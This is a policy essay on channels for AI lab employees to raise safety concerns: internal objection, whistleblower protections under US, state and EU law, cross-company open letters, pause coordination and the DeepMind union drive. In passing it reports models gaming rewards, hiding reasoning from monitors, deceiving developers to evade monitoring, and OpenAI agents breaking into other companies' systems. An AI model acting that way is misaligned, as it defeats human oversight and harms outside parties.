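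The number of Anthropic employees who knew about the draft before the leak is not public. thezvi published his criticism quickly so that employees could look into it and ask questions, and Wiblin argued that private lobbying had made it very hard for insiders to object. The critics named in these accounts are outsiders. Some staff may have objected internally, but the company made its first public concessions only after the leak.

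On 18 October Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state law in the company's leaked AI safety bill was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He said that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, and that Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking models but accepted that it must not be so high that nobody ever used the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replied that with AI the government has to be able to stop a model first and argue about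 it afterwards, because some mistakes cannot be undone.

Dario Amodei later conceded to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but he defended its overall record, pointing to commercial sacrifices such as the delayed general release of its Mythos models. His concession left open who should be able to stop a model. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts still described an early, private draft with the original thresholds in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so the changes may have been only promises at that point.

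Employees could have raised most of these objections before Anthropic approached Congress if it had shown them the draft. Sharing it with thousands of people might have made a leak more likely, but a small group of safety staff who could take objections to the board would have been manageable, and Politico obtained the text anyway.

### What insiders told Axios

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over whether their unreleased models had become too dangerous. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problems could be solved, others wanted training to stop, and there was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

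Two technical problems lay behind this. Models that learn by reward can earn it in ways their developers didn't intend, including by getting round restrictions. More capable models had also begun to hide their reasoning or to write explanations that would satisfy human monitors. The dismissed researchers' concern about monitorability may therefore have been shared more widely inside the two companies than their departure suggests.

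Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios did not name them or include executives' response to that allegation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

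More than two dozen sources are enough to establish that the disagreement was real, but too few to show how common each view was in companies with thousands of employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources' anonymity makes their claims harder to check, though it is understandable after OpenAI's leak inquiry.

The companies' replies addressed safeguards and releases, but the most worried employees were asking whether to train the next model at all. Amodei had made a promise on that question after the listing. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports that he said Anthropic would not speed up training or deployment until it had enough confidence in its models' safety and in human control over them. Employees can cite this promise to him, but he and the other executives will decide how much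 confidence is enough.

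## Whistleblowing to regulators and the public

An employee who cannot persuade Amodei or another executive can take her concern to a regulator or to the public. US law often does not protect her if she does, because ordinary whistleblower rules cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal.

### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

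On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models but have little duty to share it. Staff could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company itself. The signatories asked developers to promise four things:

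- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity;
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

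The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide for herself whether the other processes had failed. The signatories conceded that staff should use an anonymous process first if one exists. All four requests were for voluntary promises, which a company can later withdraw, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

A few weeks later, whistleblowers used existing law against OpenAI without having to show that any AI risk was illegal. In a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which *The Washington Post* reported that July, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including privately held companies, to impede reports to the agency about possible securities violations.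 In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff waive whistleblower rewards.

OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC has not announced any action over the complaint. Press coverage of the same exit papers had led OpenAI to make a concession within a week.

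### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. That month, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI as publicly known to be a large developer. Anthropic has published a compliance plan, so it evidently expects the law to cover it too.

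Any employee may report a violation of SB 53, but only "covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. *Labor Code section 1107* limits this group to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester is clearly covered. A security engineer probably is, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, but a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not be. Courts may have to decide exactly who is covered.

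The danger must also involve a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must be helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a person directs does not qualify, however destructive it is. An OpenAI employee who foresaw the July attack on Hugging Face would have had this protection only if she had good reason to expect harm on that scale.

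SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores its framework therefore breaks California law, so the protection for reports of violations covers reports of this too. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Any employee who believes her company has hidden such an incident may report it.

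Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Section 1107.1 (text on FindLaw) requires them to give the person who made a report monthly updates. They must also share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in the report. This avoids some of the filtering of concerns that pass through several managers. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter would presumably see the reports too, but Anthropic's trustees would have to hear about them from the directors they elected.

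A report made through the channel could take nearly three months to reach the board, by which time the company may have launched the model. LawAI points out that the law does not specify who must run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers. The law also doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify the person who made the report.

### What a Marram engineer could report in California

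Suppose Marram has grown into a large developer. In its framework, it promises to finish its hacking tests before any training run passes a certain size. An engineer who maintains the computing clusters learns from the logs that the latest run passed that size before the tests were finished. The logs also contain details of the model's architecture, which is a trade secret.

An employee may report a breach to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a government agency such as the attorney general's office. She does not need to be a covered employee or to show that anyone is in danger, because the breach is itself a violation. She has no explicit protection if she tells a journalist or an outside safety organisation. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had talked to METR and Redwood Research, which are not government bodies.

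Handing over the logs is riskier than making the complaint. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from being sued or prosecuted for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. But it does not stop an employer from dismissing them. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which allows employers to act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so the employees it covers seem to be in a better position.

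An engineer who reports a breach to the attorney general would do best to describe it without revealing the model's architecture. She can give the date and size of the training run, say which tests were unfinished, and identify the logs to demand. She should also see a lawyer before copying anything.

If Marram dismisses her, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. Marram then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order Marram to keep her on while the case continues, and it must consider whether her dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. She can recover damages and legal fees. The state can also fine Marram for retaliation, but only up to $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

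The burden of proof helps only employees whose complaint the law covers. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated. Harm to children from a chatbot would seldom meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed to identify some other violation to be protected.

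Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people most likely to find a problem cannot safely report it. Anthropic supported the bill.

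### New York, Illinois and federal preemption

New York's general whistleblower law covers most of what SB 53 leaves out. It protects contractors as well as employees, and covers any activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even to one person. An employee must normally try to warn her employer before going to a public body, though there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent.

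For now, the engineer would have a slightly harder case in Marram's New York office, because she would have to argue that skipping the tests created a specific danger. From 1 January 2027 she could also cite the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, which imposes duties similar to California's.

In January 2025, Illinois extended its general whistleblower law to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety. Staff there can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among states that generally protect only reports of illegal acts, but Illinois is also an exception. Few frontier researchers work in Illinois, so the change matters more as a model for other states.

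Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could threaten some of these protections. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can override a state statute. The New York and Illinois whistleblower laws look fairly safe because they apply to every industry. SB 53 is more exposed because a federal law could weaken its protections without mentioning whistleblowers. If Congress overrode California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks, the Marram engineer would no longer have a violation to report, unless federal law imposed a similar duty. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure and incident reporting in roughly this way.

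### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member countries to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, this has explicitly included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees.

A worker may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer send documents to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all anonymously. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it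 can handle the case, and report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

A company can breach its own framework without breaking the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that commits them to following a framework to show that they meet this requirement. An engineer in Marram's Dublin office would therefore need reasonable grounds to believe that skipping the hacking tests had left a serious risk unassessed. That shouldn't be difficult here, though it would be if Marram had only filed a form late.

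EU law protects her use of evidence more broadly. She may disclose trade secrets if she has reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal the breach, and she is not liable for how she obtained them unless she committed a separate crime, such as hacking. If Marram dismisses her, it must prove it had good reasons unrelated to the report. She may also go public if the authorities take no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. This provision comes close to meeting the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter, which no US law has met.

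But most frontier researchers work outside the EU. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that advises insiders, says protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. A San Francisco engineer at Marram could use the AI Office's anonymous inbox, but the directive would not protect her if the company found out. US federal trade-secret immunity might not help her either, because it covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials. The directive also doesn't cover DeepMind's London staff, though British law protects reports about dangers to health and safety.

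The AI Office gained formal powers to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models on the same day the whistleblower protections began. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. But Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". If the engineer reported Marram, the office would probably start by sending the company detailed questions, which might be enough to make it finish the tests.

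### The federal bill

No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who blow the whistle. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

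The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Its security clause might well have covered the memo about poor security that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's directors. The bill would protect staff who report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress, but not staff who tell the public.

If the Marram engineer could prove only that Marram broke its framework, her federal case would be weaker than her case in California, because no federal law requires Marram to have a framework. She would have to argue that skipping the tests was a failure to respond to a specific danger. If she succeeded, she could get better remedies than in California, including her job back, twice her lost pay, compensation and legal fees. She would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could sue if it had not decided within 180 days. Marram could not make her waive these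 rights or force her into private arbitration first.

Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the committee with jurisdiction to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

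The bill will lapse when the current session ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects them to press for laws on AI safety and workers' welfare, but a Republican president can veto such laws. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was unclear what shape the legislation would take. Whistleblower protection may have better prospects than most AI proposals because it has sponsors from both parties and costs the government little.

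### What changes when a company lists its shares

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November. Staff at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX already had it, but OpenAI's staff won't have it until the company lists.

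The SEC's reward programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, covers private companies too. Someone whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money collected. If the SEC fined Marram $20 million, the engineer could receive between $2 million and $6 million. She can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. If Marram retaliates after she has reported to the SEC in writing, she can sue for twice her lost pay.

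Her problem is connecting the skipped hacking tests to investors. She would have a plausible case if Marram's annual report stated that every training run had followed the framework and she reasonably believed that executives knew this was false. But if the report warned that Marram might depart from its framework whenever competition required it, investors would have little basis for complaining that it had misled them. A stock market listing therefore helps staff most when their company makes firm safety promises to investors, which careful lawyers will advise against.

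The table compares her position under each law.

| Law | Whom she may tell | Is a breach of the framework enough? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Managers, government agencies | Yes, at a large developer | Marram must justify dismissing her |
| New York | Her employer, then public bodies | From 2027; until then only if it creates a specific danger | Reinstatement and lost pay |
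| European Union | Managers, authorities, sometimes the public | Only if it also breaches the AI Act | Marram must justify dismissing her |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Only if it involves a specific danger | Reinstatement and double lost pay |
| Securities law | Managers, the SEC, Congress | Only if Marram misled investors | Reinstatement, double lost pay, possible reward |

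### Do protections and rewards work?

Most of the evidence on whistleblowing comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, a federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, but the industry also differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they were fired, pressured to resign or given significantly different duties.

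To reduce the problem of comparing industries, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the same federal law. Larger expected rewards led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations and a higher share of settlements. The rise in settlements suggests that the money did not mainly attract baseless claims, which should have lowered that share.

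Rewards also seem to deter fraud. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank with companies already covered by similar state laws. Accounting fraud fell by 12–22% more at the newly exposed companies. The result relies on an estimate of total fraud, including unreported fraud, but it fits the other evidence.

The record on protection against retaliation is much worse. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage. Many claims may have been weak, but Moberly also blamed officials for interpreting the law too narrowly. This is discouraging for SB 53, which puts much the same burden of proof on employers. Congress and the courts have since strengthened Sarbanes-Oxley, so success rates may have improved.

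Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 American companies made through internal hotlines. Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The hotlines may not explain all of the difference, since better-managed companies may simply encourage more reports, but the finding suggests that a large number of complaints is not necessarily a sign of trouble.

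This evidence applies only partly to AI. Investigators can usually establish how much money a fraud took, but an engineer's warning about a future model may be right even if no disaster follows. A reward based on fines is also a weak incentive when the fines are small. SB 53 pays no rewards, and 30% of its maximum penalty would be only $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and very few others were prepared to do the same. AI employees would probably benefit more from quick protection of their pay and shares than from a reward that might arrive years later.

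Nobody outside government can yet tell how much employees have used the AI-specific laws. No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known, but confidential reports would not be public. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of these reports every year from 2027.

The best-known accusation under SB 53 so far came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 would have protected an employee who reported the same thing only if they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had violated the framework, and such a belief is harder to defend when a company's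 rules are vague.

### Security and false alarms

Employers' most serious objection is that a report can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, and hackers have reason to target a regulator's inbox. This objection is a good argument against letting any worried employee publish model designs, and the Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. It is a much weaker argument against confidential reports to officials, especially since an engineer can usually describe a broken rule without revealing how the model works.

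False alarms are also a problem. A mistaken report could delay a harmless product or damage colleagues' reputations, and regulators may have many reports to sort through. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI regulator would have a harder job than the SEC because it would have far fewer specialists to decide which technical warnings to take seriously. LawAI argues that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services need specialised expertise to evaluate AI incidents and catastrophic risks.

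The laws already filter out some bad reports by requiring a reasonable belief, and SB 53 lets companies discipline staff for unrelated misconduct. A stricter standard would reduce false alarms further, but it would also silence people whose evidence is incomplete because their employer has the rest. Few employees have been willing to risk their careers, so regulators seem more likely to miss serious warnings than to be overwhelmed by frivolous ones, provided they can quickly discard messages from the few people who send thousands.

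Companies also worry that staff will go to regulators before giving managers a chance to fix a problem. New York's requirement to tell the employer first is a reasonable answer when managers can act in time, as long as the exception for imminent danger remains. It would be a poor rule when a training run is about to finish, because a week's notice might give the company enough time to complete it.

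## Joint action by employees across companies

An employee who asks her company to hold back a model often hears that a rival would release something similar anyway. Regulators can do little, because racing a competitor is legal, and her colleagues can't control the rival. Some employees have therefore tried to act together with staff at other developers. They published two large open letters in 2026, and by the autumn a few had begun to build permanent organisations.

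### Why restraint at one company can help its rival

Suppose Marram, the invented developer, has one serious rival, Tolven. Each can pause training of its next model or race ahead. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for both companies, with Marram's first.

| | Tolven pauses | Tolven races |
|---|---|---|
| Marram pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Marram races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Marram does better by racing, whatever Tolven does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Tolven pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if Tolven races. Tolven faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the real companies. A manager who tells Marram's staff that a pause would only help Tolven is right if Tolven will race regardless.

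The choice changes if each company promises to pause for as long as the other does. Marram then cannot openly race against a paused Tolven, because Tolven would restart. Marram gets 3 by keeping its promise or 2 by breaking it openly. It also gives up little by making the promise, since it never has to pause if Tolven refuses to.

Marram might still cheat in secret. If nobody notices, it gets 4. Suppose that discovery brings both companies back to 2. With a 30% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 3.4 on average (70% × 4 + 30% × 2), which is more than honesty is worth. With a 70% chance, cheating is worth only 2.6, which is less. On these numbers, Marram does better by keeping its promise if Tolven is more likely than not to catch it cheating.

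Catching a company that breaks a pact is hard because it can train a model and use it internally for months without releasing anything. An inspector would need to know how much computing power every site uses for training, and would have to report a breach before the company gained much from it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that developers want a neutral body backed by government to do this, and that some experts compare it to nuclear arms control. A pact between two companies would also leave out all other developers, including those in China.

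The temptation may be smaller than in the table, though. A company that believes the race could end in catastrophe should not value winning it at 4. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, Marram will want to pause whenever Tolven does, and neither has a reason to cheat. They might still both race out of mistrust, but then learning each other's intentions could be enough to get them to pause.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

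Employees at Google and OpenAI tried to provide that kind of information in February 2026. Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* says Anthropic refused the weapons use because it was concerned that its AI was not yet reliable enough to avoid harming Americans.

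In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", the employees asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They thought the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that, they wrote, "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

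The letter had about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI at the time of The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*. By 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Some signatories stayed publicly anonymous, but the organisers had confirmed that they were current employees. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost 1,000. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models.

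The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and agreed to one with OpenAI that, according to the Center for AI Safety, allows AI to be part of an attack with no human decision. Employees from the rival companies filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, while their executives continued to disagree. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater", and that Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

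Google employees tried again in April, when more than 560 of them asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. They pointed out that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

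Google signed anyway, as one of seven companies that agreed to make their AI available to the Pentagon for "any lawful use". The terms reportedly exclude domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. As written, these exclusions are close to what the February signatories had wanted. But the companies have no right to veto how the government uses their models, and they would struggle to find out how the models are used on a classified network.

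Google's employees had done much better over Project Maven in 2018, when the company could satisfy them by giving up one small contract. In 2026 the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, and each company that refused left more business for the rest. The letter also showed Google's engineers that OpenAI's engineers agreed with them, but the executives who signed the contracts still had no assurance about what the other company's executives would do.

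### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had many more signatories, including executives. Employees of several frontier developers published it on 28 July 2026. They worried that AI systems that do AI research could speed up development until people no longer understood or controlled the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

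akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. The total was 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 for 30 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 for 2 August.

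| Employer | Signatories in the first-day copy | Share of staff that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – |
| Others | 18 | – |

The percentages, which thezvi quotes, use slightly later signature counts and LinkedIn staff figures, with Google's percentage based on DeepMind's staff. They understate the letter's support among senior people. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. xAI was the only large American developer conspicuously missing.

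Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (nearly a quarter) stayed anonymous, even though two of the companies openly supported the letter. Some may have been afraid of their managers, and others of strangers on the internet.

### When management endorses the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" within a day or so, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so the letter can hardly be called dissent at either company. An Anthropic engineer who signed it was agreeing with her chief executive and asking the US government, rather than Anthropic, to act. A Meta employee who signed it, however, was disagreeing to some extent with Mark Zuckerberg, who attacked talk of doom that same day.

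The drafters gave up some clarity to gain broad support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, went through the text clause by clause and accused them of "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because many signatories thought AI might kill everyone. A reader could take the phrase to mean the recent break-ins. thezvi agreed that it was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people with very different views of the danger sign.

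Endorsing the letter also committed the companies to very little. According to Willison, OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open-weight models around the same time. A government can support both aims, but they could conflict because nobody can pace the use of a model once its weights are public. OpenAI did not have to explain how it would choose between them if they did.

Still, the letter was useful to employees. Before July, a researcher who wanted the option of a slowdown might have seemed disloyal, but afterwards she could point to her chief scientist's signature. The letter didn't protect her from the consequences of going further. Jacob Coxon, Jasmine Wang and the DeepMind researcher Sofia Liguori all signed, and by December Coxon and Liguori had resigned and OpenAI had dismissed Wang.

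### The September promises

In September the executives went beyond the letter. Altman told a staff meeting in the week of Coxon's resignation that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). This was close to the conditional promise in the Marram example, but it included no means of verification. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

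Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's October agreement with METR covered hardware, office space and internal tools, but not model architectures. OpenAI's pilot included redactions.

These arrangements provide part of what a conditional promise needs. METR has now worked inside both companies, so it could compare them, and someone with an employee's access has a fair chance of noticing a large training run. But neither company has agreed to a pause that METR could check. If they did, METR would also need the right to tell one company whether the other was still keeping its promise, without the other editing the answer. A weekly yes or no would be enough and would reveal nothing about a model's design.

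A pause in training shows up in the use of computing power, so the ban on seeing architectures would matter less for checking a pause than for checking a promise not to build models that hide their reasoning.

The July letter was probably not the only reason for the promises made six weeks later. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. On 21 July, a week before the letter was published, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Altman told reporters that this was the first breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI let METR in that summer to investigate the attack, not to fulfil a request from the signatories. The break-ins seem to have mattered more than the letter in Washington too. When Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, announced his support in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, he opened with the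 escaped models before turning to the letter.

Musk's support in September is further evidence against the letter having had a large effect, because hardly anyone at xAI had signed it. However, six people told The New York Times that staff had been urging executives to pause, and Altman made his offer to slow down at a meeting of employees. The incidents probably explain most of the change. The letter may have made it easier for executives to say in public what many of them already thought, because each could see that senior people at the other companies agreed.

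### The union campaign at DeepMind

Unlike an open letter, a union can keep negotiating with management. Staff at DeepMind's London office had already sent management petitions with hundreds of signatures, but one employee told The National that they got only "non-answers" in return (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition for the CWU and another union, Unite. Only CWU members voted, but recognition would cover at least 1,000 staff.

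Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the workers' demands. They wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore its old promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools, set up an independent ethics body, and give individual employees the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google rejected voluntary recognition in May but offered to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. An application can take a long time and still fail. In May 2025 the CWU applied for recognition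 at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) rejected the application more than a year later.

By 1 December, DeepMind's staff were preparing for a ballot on whether the union should negotiate for about 1,200 people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The organisers hoped more than half of the office would vote. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google had meanwhile agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new legal right of access.

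Winning the ballot may not give the union much say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management considers holiday pay and hours open to negotiation, but not which contracts or technologies people work on. If the committee orders recognition, management is largely right, because the statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. A voluntary recognition agreement could cover anything. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that the union could still embarrass Google and make it less keen to invest in Britain.

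Of the four demands, the right to refuse a project looks the most achievable. Unions routinely negotiate over what an employer can require of employees, and Google could grant this right without cancelling a contract. Because the contract would remain in place, the right would stop a project only if so many employees refused that Google could not replace them.

Some DeepMind staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop work on improvements to Gemini. British law protects a strike only if it follows a proper ballot and is over a trade dispute, which has to be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or discipline. A strike to end Google's work for Israel would therefore probably not be protected. Google also dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

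DeepMind knows that its researchers are harder to replace than most of those protesters were. After Liguori resigned over military work and published her employment contract, which banned her from disparaging DeepMind for life, the company began looking at ways to amend such clauses for existing staff. OpenAI had made a similar concession in 2024.

### Employee organisations in the United States

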